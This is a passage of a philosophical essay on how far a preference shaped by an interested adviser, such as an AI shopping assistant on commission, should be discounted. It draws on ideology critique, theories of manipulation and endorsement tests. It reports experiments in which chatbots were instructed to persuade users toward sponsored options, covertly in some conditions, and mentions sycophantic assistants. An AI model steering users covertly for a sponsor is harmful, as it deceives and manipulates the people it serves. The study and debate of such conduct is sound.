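How far an adviser's recommendation supports an option surely depends on what the adviser would have said if the option were worse. If a friend calls every film wonderful, her praise for tonight's film is no reason to see it. The claim that a stake in the choice makes a recommendation depend less on the option's merits is empirical, and it can be false in a particular case. In the flight tests by Wu and colleagues, some models followed the request to favour sponsors far less often than others.

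A stake also affects only some comparisons. If a shop earns the same fixed fee on every laptop, it has no reason to favour one model over another, so Mara doesn't need to discount its advice about which model to buy. But the shop gains if she buys a laptop instead of repairing her old one, so its advice on that question is suspect. Since a preference is always for one thing over another, Mara has to ask whether the adviser gains from that particular ranking.

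### The laptop in numbers

The size of the discount depends on two probabilities, namely how likely the adviser is to recommend the laptop if it suits Mara and how likely if it doesn't. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence,

odds after the advice = odds before the advice × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Before she hears any advice, Mara thinks there is a 50% chance the laptop will suit her. A disinterested adviser, who sometimes makes mistakes, recommends it with probability 0.8 if it suits her and 0.2 if it doesn't. The recommendation is four times as likely if the laptop suits her, so her odds should rise from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. An interested adviser recommends it with probability 0.95 if it suits her and 0.70 if it doesn't. That recommendation is only about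 1.36 times as likely if the laptop suits her, so she should be about 58% confident.

| Adviser | Recommends it if it suits her | Recommends it if it doesn't | Chance it suits her after a recommendation | Chance it suits her if the adviser declines to recommend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Interested | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Either, equally likely | 87.5% | 45% | 66% | 19% |

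These figures come from a hypothetical group of 200 people like Mara, half of whom the laptop suits. The disinterested adviser recommends it to 80 of the people it suits and 20 of the others, so 80 of the 100 recommendations are good. The interested adviser recommends it to 95 of the people it suits and 70 of the others, so 95 of the 165 recommendations are good. The interested adviser reaches 15 more people who would benefit, but also gives 50 more people a recommendation that is bad for them. Nobody who hears a recommendation can tell from the words alone whether it is good for her.

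The difference can change what Mara should buy. Earlier, the expensive laptop was worth 80 to her if its battery lasted all day and 40 if it didn't, and the cheap one was worth 65. If the expensive laptop suits her exactly when its battery lasts all day, she should prefer it only if she is more than 62.5% confident that it does. A disinterested recommendation raises the expensive laptop's expected value to 72, so she should buy it, but an interested one raises it only to about 63, so she should stay with the cheap one.

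Often Mara won't know whether the adviser has a stake. If she starts out thinking each possibility equally likely, a recommendation should raise her estimate of the chance of a stake from 50% to 62%, because interested advisers recommend the laptop more often. She should then be about 66% confident, which is below the midpoint between the 58% warranted by an interested adviser's recommendation and the 80% warranted by a disinterested one's.

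Hidden interests therefore make honest advisers less credible. Mara has 66% confidence in either adviser's recommendation, when she should have 80% in the honest adviser's and 58% in the interested adviser's. She would still buy the laptop at 66%. But if she thought more than about 68% of advisers had a hidden stake, a recommendation from an adviser whose interests she didn't know would no longer change her mind, so an honest adviser couldn't help her by recommending the laptop.

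Advice against the adviser's own interest carries more weight. An interested adviser fails to recommend the laptop with probability 0.05 if it suits Mara and 0.30 if it doesn't, so the adviser is six times as likely not to recommend it when it doesn't suit her. For a disinterested adviser, the ratio is four. If an assistant on commission tells Mara not to bother with the expensive laptop, she should therefore take this more seriously than the same advice from a product tester.

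This holds only if the adviser gives up something by declining. A shop that talks Mara out of one laptop and into another that earns it a higher commission gives up nothing. It might also advise her against a cheap accessory to win her trust before it recommends an expensive computer.

Real values for these probabilities are hard to find. The flight experiments measured something close to the second, the rate at which a model recommends a sponsored option that is worse for most users. They didn't measure how often the same models would recommend a sponsored flight that was the better choice, and nobody can calculate the ratio without both rates. A model that recommended the sponsored flight half the time when it was worse might recommend it nearly always when it was better, and its advice would then still carry some information.

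### What the discount leaves in place

If Mara learned that the assistant would have recommended the laptop to everyone, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and her probability that the laptop suits her would return to 50%, where it started. She would have lost her reason to think it does, without gaining a reason to think it doesn't. People who feel cheated can easily overcorrect. If she drops to 30% on learning of the commission, she is treating the operator's profit as evidence against the laptop.

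An influencer's profit is sometimes evidence that a preference is less likely to serve the person. For example, a maker may pay the highest commissions on products that would not sell on their merits. If an adviser recommended a laptop with probability 0.6 when it suited people like Mara and 0.9 when it didn't, a recommendation should lower her confidence that the laptop suits her from 50% to 40%. But the existence of a commission doesn't support this conclusion unless she also knows something about how the maker sets commissions.

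Independent evidence can restore confidence in the preference. Suppose a disinterested tester also recommends the laptop that the assistant on commission recommended. If the two judgements are independent given whether the laptop suits Mara, she can multiply the ratios. Her odds become 1.36 × 4, or about 5.4 to 1, so she should be about 84% confident. That is slightly more than the tester alone would justify, so she was right to give the assistant's advice some weight.

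She can't multiply the ratios if the tester copied his verdict from the assistant, or if both relied on the maker's figures. Asking the same assistant five times doesn't give her five independent pieces of evidence either, because the commission could affect all five answers in the same way. The easiest way to get independent evidence may be to borrow the laptop for a day and see how long the battery lasts.

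The assistant may also give Mara reasons she can check, such as a link to a battery test. Once she has checked it, she no longer depends on the assistant's word for the result, so the discount on that point should shrink. Some of it should remain, because the assistant chose what to show her. A true report about the battery is weaker support for buying the laptop if the assistant would not have mentioned a dim screen.

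The unreliability argument uses the origin of a preference only to judge how much support the advice gives, and it does not discount any other reasons for the preference. It therefore avoids the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a view by its origin and ignoring the reasons for it. Someone who said "you want that laptop only because a shop earned a commission, so it is the wrong laptop" would be making this mistake. When a belief rests on someone's word, facts about that person are relevant to whether one should hold it. Courts ask about a witness's eyesight for the same reason.

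### Judges in their own cause

A similar argument appears in political philosophy. Aytac and Rossi (2023), in *Ideology Critique without Morality*, ask what is wrong with the beliefs that powerful groups spread about their own power. They belong to a group of philosophers who, according to Magaña (2025), criticise ideologies for epistemic flaws, meaning flaws in how beliefs relate to evidence, rather than on moral grounds.

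Aytac and Rossi open with the example of a patriarchal society in which people widely believe that "father has everyone's best interests at heart". If the belief persists because fathers teach it to their children, it is suspect, since the fathers are in effect judges in their own cause. Aytac and Rossi compare the fathers to an author who reviews her own manuscript. She may be the best critic of her work, but an editor who knowingly relied on her review would be reckless.

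The fathers would probably have taught the belief even if it were false, so in the terms of the laptop example, the likelihood ratio is low. This argument holds even if the belief is true and patriarchy is just, and some fathers may really have everyone's interests at heart.

Aytac and Rossi rely on research into motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept or reject information according to whether it suits one's group. People in every group reason this way, so members of a dominant group are likely to overrate the case for their own position. But a dominant group can also spread its beliefs to everyone else and protect those beliefs from challenge, and subordinate groups may then repeat them sincerely.

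This leads to a test with two conditions. A belief fails if hierarchical power explains why it is widespread and its persistence helps preserve the social order on which that power depends. People then have a conclusive reason to reject the belief. They also have a reason to withdraw support from the institutions it helps sustain, but this reason is only pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. As with Mara's laptop, there might be other reasons to support the institutions.

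Aytac and Rossi answer the charge of the genetic fallacy by separating the content of a belief from the process that produced it. One person might support absolute monarchy because of childhood indoctrination, and another because the argument in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* persuaded her. Exposing the indoctrination undermines the first person's support for monarchy but doesn't affect the strength of Hobbes's argument. Similarly, one shopper might want a laptop because an assistant kept praising it, and another might want the same laptop because she had compared the battery tests.

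Their account is loosely inspired by Bernard Williams's critical theory principle, but it appeals to evidence, whereas Williams appeals to freedom. They open their article with a line from the *Federalist Papers* on why nobody may judge his own case: "his interest would certainly bias his judgment". Their best-known critic would object to the word "certainly".

### From political beliefs to consumer wants

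In *Against Realist Ideology Critique*, Sleat (2025) argues that a group's interest in a belief justifies only suspicion. A group can have such an interest without reasoning badly about the belief, so the interest alone can't show that people who hold the belief lack warrant for it. Sleat adds that it is unclear what, if anything, follows from suspicion.

This objection is serious for a view that sorts beliefs into warranted and unwarranted, but less so for discounting, which comes in degrees. The 70% in Mara's example already allows for interested advisers who check their facts and hold back when a product is bad. Given those numbers, the suspicion accounts for the drop from 80% to 58%. Sleat's point still matters because someone has to supply the numbers. A critic who knows only that a firm has a stake, not how the stake affects its advice, can't say how large the discount should be.

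Sleat also finds the test too blunt. Every dominant group has an interest in the beliefs that justify its dominance, so the test would seem to condemn the ideology of every hierarchy. Aytac and Rossi accept that it may condemn the beliefs behind many states, corporations and families, and call this a feature of their view.

Commerce has the same problem, because every seller gains when people want its product. If four laptop makers' assistants each praised their own maker's product to Mara, and she discounted all four equally, she would have no new reason to rank one above another. That seems right, since four sales pitches are a poor basis for choosing. The discount is more useful when she can tell which adviser's stake changes its advice the most.

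According to Sleat, many beliefs that serve somebody's interest are also true, and we are warranted in holding true beliefs whoever benefits. The first claim is correct, and explains why Mara shouldn't count the shop's profit against the laptop. The second is too strong, because a true belief can be unwarranted. If Mara had picked the laptop by tossing a coin, she might be right that it suits her, but she would have no warrant for believing it.

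Sleat's most interesting objection concerns motivated reasoning. Suppose a parent refuses to believe that her child takes drugs, despite overwhelming evidence. We already think she is wrong, and we say she is deceiving herself to explain why. He concludes that anyone who accuses a group of motivated reasoning must show that its beliefs are mistaken as well as convenient. In their example of Turkish leaders who portray protesters as unruly women and youngsters, Aytac and Rossi would have to show that the portrayal is wrong, but they hoped to avoid judging the content of beliefs at all.

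The laptop argument doesn't depend on this accusation. The operator may know that the battery is poor and still instruct the assistant to recommend the laptop. The commission then changes what the assistant tells Mara without distorting what anyone at the firm believes. A language model can also follow a sponsor's instruction without having a group identity to protect. The argument requires only that the recommendation would have been much the same if the laptop had been bad for her. She can test whether it is bad by running the battery down, which is easier than settling whether a description of protesters is fair.

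The two arguments also lead to different conclusions about a case that Aytac and Rossi mention in a footnote. They endorse the view that even if motivated reasoning were reliable, the resulting beliefs would be unjustified, because people would not hold them for the good reasons available. A discount on these grounds would not help Mara. If the commission never changed the assistant's advice, she could trust it as much as she trusts a tester of equal skill.

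The political argument also differs from the commercial one in its target, which limits how much it can support the commercial argument. Aytac and Rossi criticise power that justifies itself, where the people in charge teach that they should be in charge. They exempt a maths teacher who convinces her class that Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Even if her belief in her own authority is motivated, her belief in the theorem need not be. They add that a student who accepts the theorem mainly because the teacher said so hasn't grasped it.

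Mara's case falls between the father's and the teacher's. The claim that a laptop has a good battery does not justify the shop's power over anyone, so her case is not circular like the father's. But unlike the teacher, the shop profits if its claim is believed. A closer parallel to the father would be an assistant that persuaded Mara to trust it more than her friends. She would then prefer its advice because it had advised her to, and asking it whether she should trust it would not help her.

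Competition can also partly correct for a seller's interest. Aytac and Rossi worry about beliefs that power protects from challenge, but a laptop shop in a busy market has rivals with every reason to point out the poor battery. This correction weakens if Mara asks one assistant about everything and never hears from the rivals.

Sleat suggests that the argument is really about how close an idea is to power, and that it could in principle apply beyond politics to legal, aesthetic or technological ideas. But he has in mind ideas that an authority uses to justify itself, and most product recommendations do not serve that purpose. The unreliability argument for discounting Mara's preference therefore needs its own evidence about commissions and advice.

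Rossi (2024), in *Critical Responsiveness*, extends the test from beliefs to preferences. Political scientists often judge a democracy by how closely its policies match what the public wants. Rossi objects that a match is no evidence by itself that people have reason to support their rulers, since the rulers may have shaped people's values. He proposes filtering out preferences that fail the test before using the rest to judge a regime.

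An operator that boasted of its satisfied customers would face a similar objection if its assistant had taught them what to want. But Rossi's filter applies to how people came to believe that those in power deserve support. It can exclude a preference that rests on a flawed belief, so it is a good model for discounting instrumental preferences. It gives less guidance about preferences that don't rest on a belief.

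### Influence that does not track reasons

Someone can influence Mara in a way that seems objectionable even though she ends up with the right laptop. The philosopher Moti Gorin's account of manipulation helps to explain why. He calls manipulation "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018), and adds that such influence need not bypass or subvert the person's rationality.

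Suppose the operator writes twenty true sentences about the laptop, tests them on thousands of visitors and keeps the three that sell the most laptops. One is that the battery lasts all day. This may be an excellent reason for Mara to buy the laptop, and she may weigh it rationally. But the operator kept the sentence because it sold laptops, and would have kept a bad reason that sold just as many. On one natural reading of Gorin's account, this is manipulation, because the operator doesn't care whether the reason is good.

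Such indifference often lowers the likelihood ratio, but it doesn't have to. If most visitors are good judges of laptops, the sentences that sell will tend to be those that give good reasons, so a firm that cared only about sales could give fairly reliable advice by accident. A preference can also rest on unreliable advice without manipulation. A sycophantic assistant gives poor advice even if nobody at the firm meant it to, and Gorin's word "deliberately" excludes that case from manipulation.

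His account therefore bears more directly on whether the firm acted wrongly than on whether the preference is a poor guide. The encyclopedia also describes Massimo Renzo's version, in which a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. If the operator manipulates Mara into buying the right laptop for the wrong reason, she has a complaint against the operator even though the laptop suits her.

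Defenders of accounts of this type must say whether an influence has to track objective or subjective reasons. If a laptop's battery fails after three hours, Mara has an objective reason not to buy it. But if every published test reports that the battery lasts all day, she also has a subjective reason to buy it. An honest assistant that passes on those tests tracks the subjective reason and misses the objective one. According to the encyclopedia, the approach is difficult to evaluate until its defenders settle which kind of reason matters. The unreliability argument depends on the objective reading, because it concerns whether the laptop would in fact serve her.

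Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence, which fits an undisclosed commission. Robert Noggle defines it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, which would include trying to give someone a false belief about a battery. Neither definition clearly covers nagging, which is open and not obviously a trick, so some writers also count pressure as manipulation. Mara doesn't need to settle this dispute to decide how much to discount her preference. If an assistant reminds her every morning that the sale ends on Friday, she learns nothing new about the laptop from the tenth reminder, so any strength it adds to her preference is no evidence that the laptop suits her.

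The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made a more sweeping charge in 1958, when he called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire". He compared its target to a man whom demons had filled with a passion for goods such as silk shirts. Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates people, and Michael Phillips gathered evidence in 1997 that its critics vastly overestimate its power. But even if Galbraith was right about that power, a man who suddenly wants silk shirts may not be mistaken about silk.

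### Tastes

The unreliability argument starts with a preference that is based on a belief. Suppose instead that Mara's taste for brushed metal came from the assistant's pictures and descriptions and isn't based on any belief. To calculate a likelihood ratio, she would need to know how likely the assistant was to encourage this taste if it were wrong for her, and it is hard to say what would make it wrong.

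Sleat raises a related problem about normative judgements, which concern what is good or right. When the parent denies that her child takes drugs, we can point to the evidence she ignored. We have no agreed account of the corresponding mistake when somebody misjudges a question of value. Mara's taste is even harder to fault, because it need not involve any judgement that evidence could refute.

It is also unclear what view she should return to after the discount. For the battery, she can go back to the 50% she started with. She was indifferent to brushed metal at first, but that indifference was no better informed about how metal looks than her new preference.

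The argument does apply to beliefs that accompany a taste. Mara probably expects to go on liking brushed metal for as long as she owns the laptop. If the assistant encouraged her enthusiasm just before a sale, and would have done so no matter how soon it would fade, she has reason to doubt that expectation. If she waits a month before buying and still likes brushed metal, most of that doubt is gone, even though the commission is still part of how she came to like it.

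The argument could also apply to how Mara acquires tastes. A firm that earns more from expensive tastes has a reason to encourage them whether or not they are good for people. As with the laptop, the firm's encouragement is therefore little evidence that Mara is better off with the taste. This might matter if the taste leads her to spend money she needs for rent.

But this version works only if we can judge whether a taste is good for Mara by some standard other than the taste itself. Her health, savings or other preferences might provide one. An expensive taste can be bad for her by all three standards, but a harmless preference between two finishes at the same price is not. If Mara's good consists in getting what she wants, and she now wants brushed metal, then a brushed-metal laptop is to that extent good for her, whoever led her to want it.

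## Would people give up the preference if they knew whose interest shaped it?

Evidence can't refute Mara's taste for brushed metal, but she may still object to how she acquired it. Suppose she learns that the operator tested thousands of pictures on its visitors and showed her the few that made people want the most expensive finish. She might drop the taste at once, or she might not mind and go on liking the metal.

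A second argument for discounting is that a preference is less a person's own, and so has less normative authority, if she would reject the process that produced it. The argument doesn't require her to be mistaken about anything, so it applies to basic preferences as well as instrumental ones. The usual way to apply it is the endorsement test, which means asking whether she would keep the preference after learning how it formed and whose interest it served.

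### A want and its history

For Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, a desire is a person's own if, on reflection, she now approves of it. Arrington relied on this idea to defend advertising, arguing that he fully accepts most of the desires advertisements give him and often buys the same product again without regret. Roger Crisp replied in 1987 that people also have a strong desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge. A desire that an advertiser plants in secret therefore conflicts with something else they want.

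Present approval is a weak test if an influencer who can create a desire can also create the approval. In 1991 John Christman proposed looking at the desire's history. Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, applies this proposal to advertising and quotes its three conditions. In slightly simpler words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if

1. she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
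2. her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection; and
3. her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Mara never noticed her taste developing, so the second half of condition 1 applies to her. The question is whether she would have resisted if she had watched the operator choose its pictures. The word "minimally" in condition 3 keeps the standard low enough for ordinary, distracted shoppers to meet it. According to Aylsworth, small children probably don't meet it, and a brainwashed cult member might not.

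Christman's conditions concern the process, while the endorsement test concerns the preference, so they can give different results. Mara might be furious about the pictures, and sure that she would have resisted them, yet still like the look of the metal. She would then keep the preference but fail condition 1. Aylsworth sometimes asks whether a person would accept the process and sometimes whether she would reject the desire after reflecting on the process.

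In Enoch's example, a kidnapped man comes to love the piano. He would have resisted the kidnapping, but he might have welcomed his growing love of playing if he had noticed it. Condition 1 depends on the part of the history that formed the want. Mara may likewise resent the commission but be glad that somebody taught her to notice how things are made.

### Means and ends that a person would accept

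In this debate, persuasive advertising means advertising that works by something other than information and argument. Critics usually object that it bypasses people's reason. Aylsworth thinks this objection condemns too much. He describes Samantha, who has tried everything to stop smoking and asks a hypnotist for help. If the hypnotist succeeds by playing on an unconscious fear, he has bypassed her reason, but it would be odd to say he has violated her autonomy.

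Two more examples involve news on social media. In one, a site stokes a woman's unconscious fears, and she buys products she doesn't need. In the other, Ricardo tells a site that he wants to read a wider range of views, but he keeps going back to the same few partisan outlets. The site exploits his unconscious desire for sex appeal by showing him ads that hint that reading widely makes people attractive. He begins to read more widely and says he enjoys it.

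Both sites manipulate their users. Aylsworth argues that the woman would reject the process if she knew about it, while Ricardo might accept it because it served an aim he had told the site about. Ricardo might instead find the trick repugnant, in which case the desire is not his own. Aylsworth concludes that an advertiser who manipulates people wrongs them only if they would not accept its means or its ends.

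A firm's profit is one such end. Aylsworth expects that most consumers would not endorse it as a good reason for manipulating their desires. Suppose a friend uses the same means as the operator, sending Mara the same pictures of brushed metal, chosen just as carefully, but does so because he wants her to enjoy the things she works with. If Mara would accept the friend's end but not the operator's, the commission determines whether the taste is her own. The unreliability argument could not provide this kind of reason for discounting a taste.

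But a firm's profit doesn't by itself make the end unacceptable. The outlets Ricardo now reads gain from his visits, and a hypnotist presumably charges a fee. Aylsworth himself would consent to an exercise or language app that nags him to keep up a daily streak. In these cases the firm makes money by promoting an end the person has set. An operator that gives Mara a taste for expensive finishes, by contrast, works against her resolution to repair what she owns. If she had asked the assistant to help her appreciate design, its influence would be easier to accept, even if the commission were the same.

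Aylsworth's claim about what most consumers would endorse is empirical, but he cites no survey to support it. He also accepts that reasonable people may disagree about which influences they would allow, so his argument can't justify applying the same discount to everyone's commercially shaped preferences.

A person's answer may also depend on how someone describes the process. "The shop showed you some attractive pictures" and "the shop tested thousands of pictures to find the ones that make people spend more" could both be true of Mara's case, and she is more likely to accept the process if she hears the first description. Christman's conditions don't specify how much detail she needs.

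### What a firm can say in its own defence

The political philosopher Bernard Williams held that a state must offer each of its subjects an acceptable justification of its power. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2021) explains that, under his critical theory principle, people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power that needs justifying produced that acceptance. If people believe their government is legitimate only because its schools and broadcasters taught them to, their agreement doesn't help to justify its power.

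Aytac argues that the fault is circular reasoning. Pupils trust their instructors because they think the system is just, and they think it is just because the instructors told them so. They need an independent way to judge the instructors. Aytac and Rossi later made a similar argument about judges in their own cause. In Williams's version, a person who discovers that somebody's power is the "sole reason" she accepts a moral claim no longer has a reason to accept it.

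The principle does not fully apply to Mara's case. Williams had coercive power in mind. He counted indoctrination as coercive, but Aytac points out that a state which indoctrinates children through compulsory schooling also relies on threats against their parents. Mara, by contrast, can close the assistant's window. Her taste for brushed metal is also not a justification. People accept a justification for reasons and should give it up if those reasons fail, but a taste may not rest on reasons.

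The principle carries over best to a firm's defence of itself. Suppose a critic accuses the operator of training people to want expensive finishes, and the operator replies that its customers love those finishes and keep buying them. If the operator's influence produced that love, the operator is assuming that the influence was acceptable, which is what the critic disputes. Arrington's appeal to the products he buys again without regret has the same weakness.

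This conclusion limits what the operator can argue, but Mara's taste can still give her a reason to buy the laptop. The conclusion also holds only if the influence is the main source of her taste. If people who never used the assistant like brushed metal just as much, the operator can point to them.

A firm whose defence fails in this way has not necessarily wronged anyone. Aytac makes a similar point against Williams. Some citizens may support their state because they identify with its rulers, and may do so because of how the state treats other people. The state's power produced their support, so the support fails Williams's test, even though the state did not coerce them. Aytac concludes that failing the test doesn't prove domination.

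### An experiment with sponsored books

Researchers can test whether people would reject a preference after learning about a commercial influence on it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) came close to doing so. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 American readers of e-books browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real titles and each chose one to receive. The system had randomly selected a fifth of the books they saw to be sponsored, and most of the readers did not know this.

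The researchers assigned each participant to one of five groups. One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the first chatbot group, the chatbot placed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the second, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. The third group used the same persuasive chatbot, but was also warned about the promotion and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. In the fourth, the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

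| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book before debriefing | Kept it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuasive chatbot with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Covertly persuasive chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

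People who chose at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Search and the neutral chatbot raised this rate only slightly, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. The persuasive chatbot raised it to 61.2%, nearly three times the rate with search. The instruction to persuade therefore had a much larger effect than the switch from a search page to a conversation. Results did not differ significantly between the five models.

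Labels did little to protect people. The rate was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, since the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for chatbots that take the user's side on a personal issue.

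The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Most people who talked to the persuasive chatbot noticed no bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it favoured. When the chatbot tried to hide its persuasion, the detection score fell to 9.5%. It also became less persuasive, but still produced nearly twice as many sponsored choices as search.

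The chatbots praised the sponsored books heavily, but their treatment of the other books better predicted whether people chose a sponsored one. People were more likely to do so when the chatbot did more to add caveats to the unsponsored books or describe them flatly. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the researchers can't be sure that the tactics caused the choices. If they did, a reader who learns only that her book was sponsored doesn't know the most important fact about how she came to prefer it, which is that the chatbot made the other books look dull.

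The chatbot also had unusually strong instructions to "strongly nudge" people towards sponsored books. In the two conditions without disclosure, the instructions included a statement that the participants had consented to deception. The results show what an operator could achieve if it wanted to, not what typical shopping assistants do.

Participants also rated their experience on a scale from 1 to 5. The persuasive and neutral chatbots both averaged 4.16, well above search at 3.85, so people seem to have enjoyed the conversation equally whether or not the chatbot was steering them. An operator therefore couldn't cite the persuasive chatbot's rating as proof that customers like being persuaded, and we can infer little from it about whether people would accept the steering.

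### The debriefing as an endorsement test

After choosing a book, each participant could keep it or take a dollar instead. Salvi and colleagues then explained the experiment's true purpose, revealed which books had been sponsored, and let everyone choose again. The second choice is a rough test of whether participants endorsed their preference, because they now knew about the promotion.

Before the debriefing, about 36% of participants kept their book. The differences between the five conditions were small enough to be due to chance, so people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot valued their choices about as much as everyone else. The debriefing then lowered that share by about 5 points in each of the three persuasive conditions, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by 1.2 points with search. Only the drop in the search condition was small enough to be due to chance.

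These percentages are of all participants, including those who had taken the dollar at first. Among people who had talked to the persuasive chatbot without labels, about 152 initially kept their book, and 26 of them, or about one in six, switched to the dollar after the debriefing. Five people switched from the dollar to the book. In the search group, about 133 people initially kept their book, and 10 of them, or about one in thirteen, switched to the dollar.

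The figures for the persuasive chatbot include people who had chosen an unsponsored book and so had less reason to reconsider. If all 26 people who switched had chosen sponsored books, and sponsored books were as common among people who had kept their book as among everyone else, then about 28% of those who had kept a sponsored book gave it up, which is still a minority.

This is some evidence against the view that people would disown their preferences as soon as they learned of a commercial influence. But the test compared a book with a dollar, whereas the chatbot had changed how people ranked one book against another. A reader might have wished she had picked a different novel and still preferred the sponsored one to a dollar. Letting people swap books would have been a better test of the preference the chatbot created.

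The stakes were also small. The books cost $7.40 on average, but nearly two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar from the start, so the test is weak evidence about whether most people endorsed their choice of book. Someone who learns that a commission influenced her choice of mortgage has far more reason to reconsider.

Because the researchers assigned sponsorship at random, the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others in the catalogue. A reader who learned that her book was sponsored had no particular reason to think it was bad. The sponsored books may still have been worse than what readers would have chosen for themselves, since a reader's favourite among five books usually suits her better than one picked at random. Real sponsors might include sellers whose products would sell poorly without promotion, and people might then be less willing to keep what they chose.

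The experiment also can't isolate the effect of a commercial interest, because no group learned that someone without one had influenced them. The participants may have objected to the deception or to persuasion by a machine, and might have reacted the same way if a librarian had programmed the chatbot to promote her favourite novels. They also learned that they had taken part in an experiment, so they had no real sponsor to resent.

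Two other results suggest that commercial interest doesn't fully explain the reaction. The share of keepers also fell among people who used the neutral chatbot, which did not try to persuade anyone, and the fall was not clearly smaller than in the persuasive conditions. People who had seen the labels already knew about the promotion, but they reacted to the debriefing as strongly as people who hadn't. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the labelled group hadn't connected the labels with the chatbot's arguments, and that they learned more from the debriefing, which presented the study as one about manipulation.

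Finally, people who wanted a novel because the chatbot called it gripping may have given it up because they trusted the praise less, as the unreliability argument recommends, and not because of whose preference it was. To test endorsement separately, a researcher would have to study a preference that doesn't depend on the chatbot's word, such as a taste, or let people read a few chapters first. The researcher could then tell half of them that a sponsor had chosen which book to promote, and the other half that a disinterested librarian had. If more people in the first group asked to swap books, the sponsor's interest would be the likely reason.

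### Endorsement that the influence produced

A skilled influencer can make people endorse the preferences it gives them, so the most effective persuasion may be the most likely to pass the test. Richard Lippke made this objection to Arrington in 1989. He argued that advertising promotes not only particular products but also a way of life based on buying things. A person who has accepted that way of life will approve of her desire for a new product.

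In the book experiment, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as anyone else. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot created genuine conviction. That may be right, but a successful manipulator would also produce conviction, so the keep rates can't show whether the preferences were the readers' own.

Christman's second condition is meant to deal with this problem by discounting approval that came from something that inhibits reflection. The condition is easy to apply to hypnosis or exhaustion, but harder to apply to an assistant that Mara has consulted every day for two years. The assistant may never have discouraged her from thinking, but it may have changed what she regards as an acceptable influence.

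Andrew Sneddon sets a stricter condition for autonomy than Christman does. He argues that a person must be able to question her whole idea of a good life, and that advertising weakens this ability by making other ways of living harder to imagine. Anne Cunningham objects that this would limit autonomy to the few people who think hard about the meaning of life. Aylsworth replies on Sneddon's behalf that having the ability may be enough, even if a person rarely uses it.

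Aylsworth also says that people who endorse a desire should ask where the standard they judged it by came from. He might be glad that an app makes him exercise, for example, but he should also ask whether he wants to exercise only because he has absorbed an unrealistic idea of how his body should look. This advice is sensible, but it's unclear when to stop asking, because every standard has a history. Mara can at least consult standards that predate the assistant, such as her resolution to repair things. But if she always did this, she could never learn from the assistant that the resolution was a mistake.

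### Misjudging what shaped a choice

To apply the endorsement test, a person has to know how much the influence affected her, and people often misjudge this. *First Impressions* (2026) studied people who made decisions with the help of user reviews and AI summaries. Most of them were sceptical of the summaries and said they relied more on the reviews. But the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as people said they were, and they often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful. Such a person might endorse her preference because she wrongly believes the AI had little to do with it.

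People can also endorse choices they never made. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers ask someone to choose between two options, then show her the rejected one as if she had picked it and ask her to explain why. Many people don't notice the switch and give reasons for the option they had turned down. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) used this method with 50 people who compared pairs of written responses, a task much like the ratings that firms use to train AI systems. A person's sincere defense of a preference is therefore weak evidence that the preference is her own.

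A person may also be angry about how she got a preference and reject it even though it is good for her. Salvi and colleagues describe the fall in their experiment as reactance, the tendency to resist attempts to control one's choices. For example, a reader might try to spite a chatbot by giving up a novel she would have loved, which would deprive her of the novel without harming the chatbot.

Learning about an influence can also change what people think of an adviser more than it changes what they want. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in AI advice. After a debriefing, people in the control group rated the advice nearly one point less accurate than they had before, and also more biased. People who had used the interface lowered their accuracy rating by about 0.6 points, perhaps because they were already more suspicious. These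 ratings don't show whether people regretted their choices, since a person can think badly of advice and still be glad of what she chose.

Waiting is one remedy for anger. If Mara hears about the operator's pictures on Monday and decides on Tuesday that she hates brushed metal, she can ask herself again in a month. Christman's third condition may also help, since a decision made in a temper might not count as even minimally rational. But anger isn't always a mistake. If Mara still rejects the taste after she has calmed down, because she doesn't want a shop to decide what she finds beautiful, her reason should count in the endorsement test.

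### Agreeing to the influence in advance

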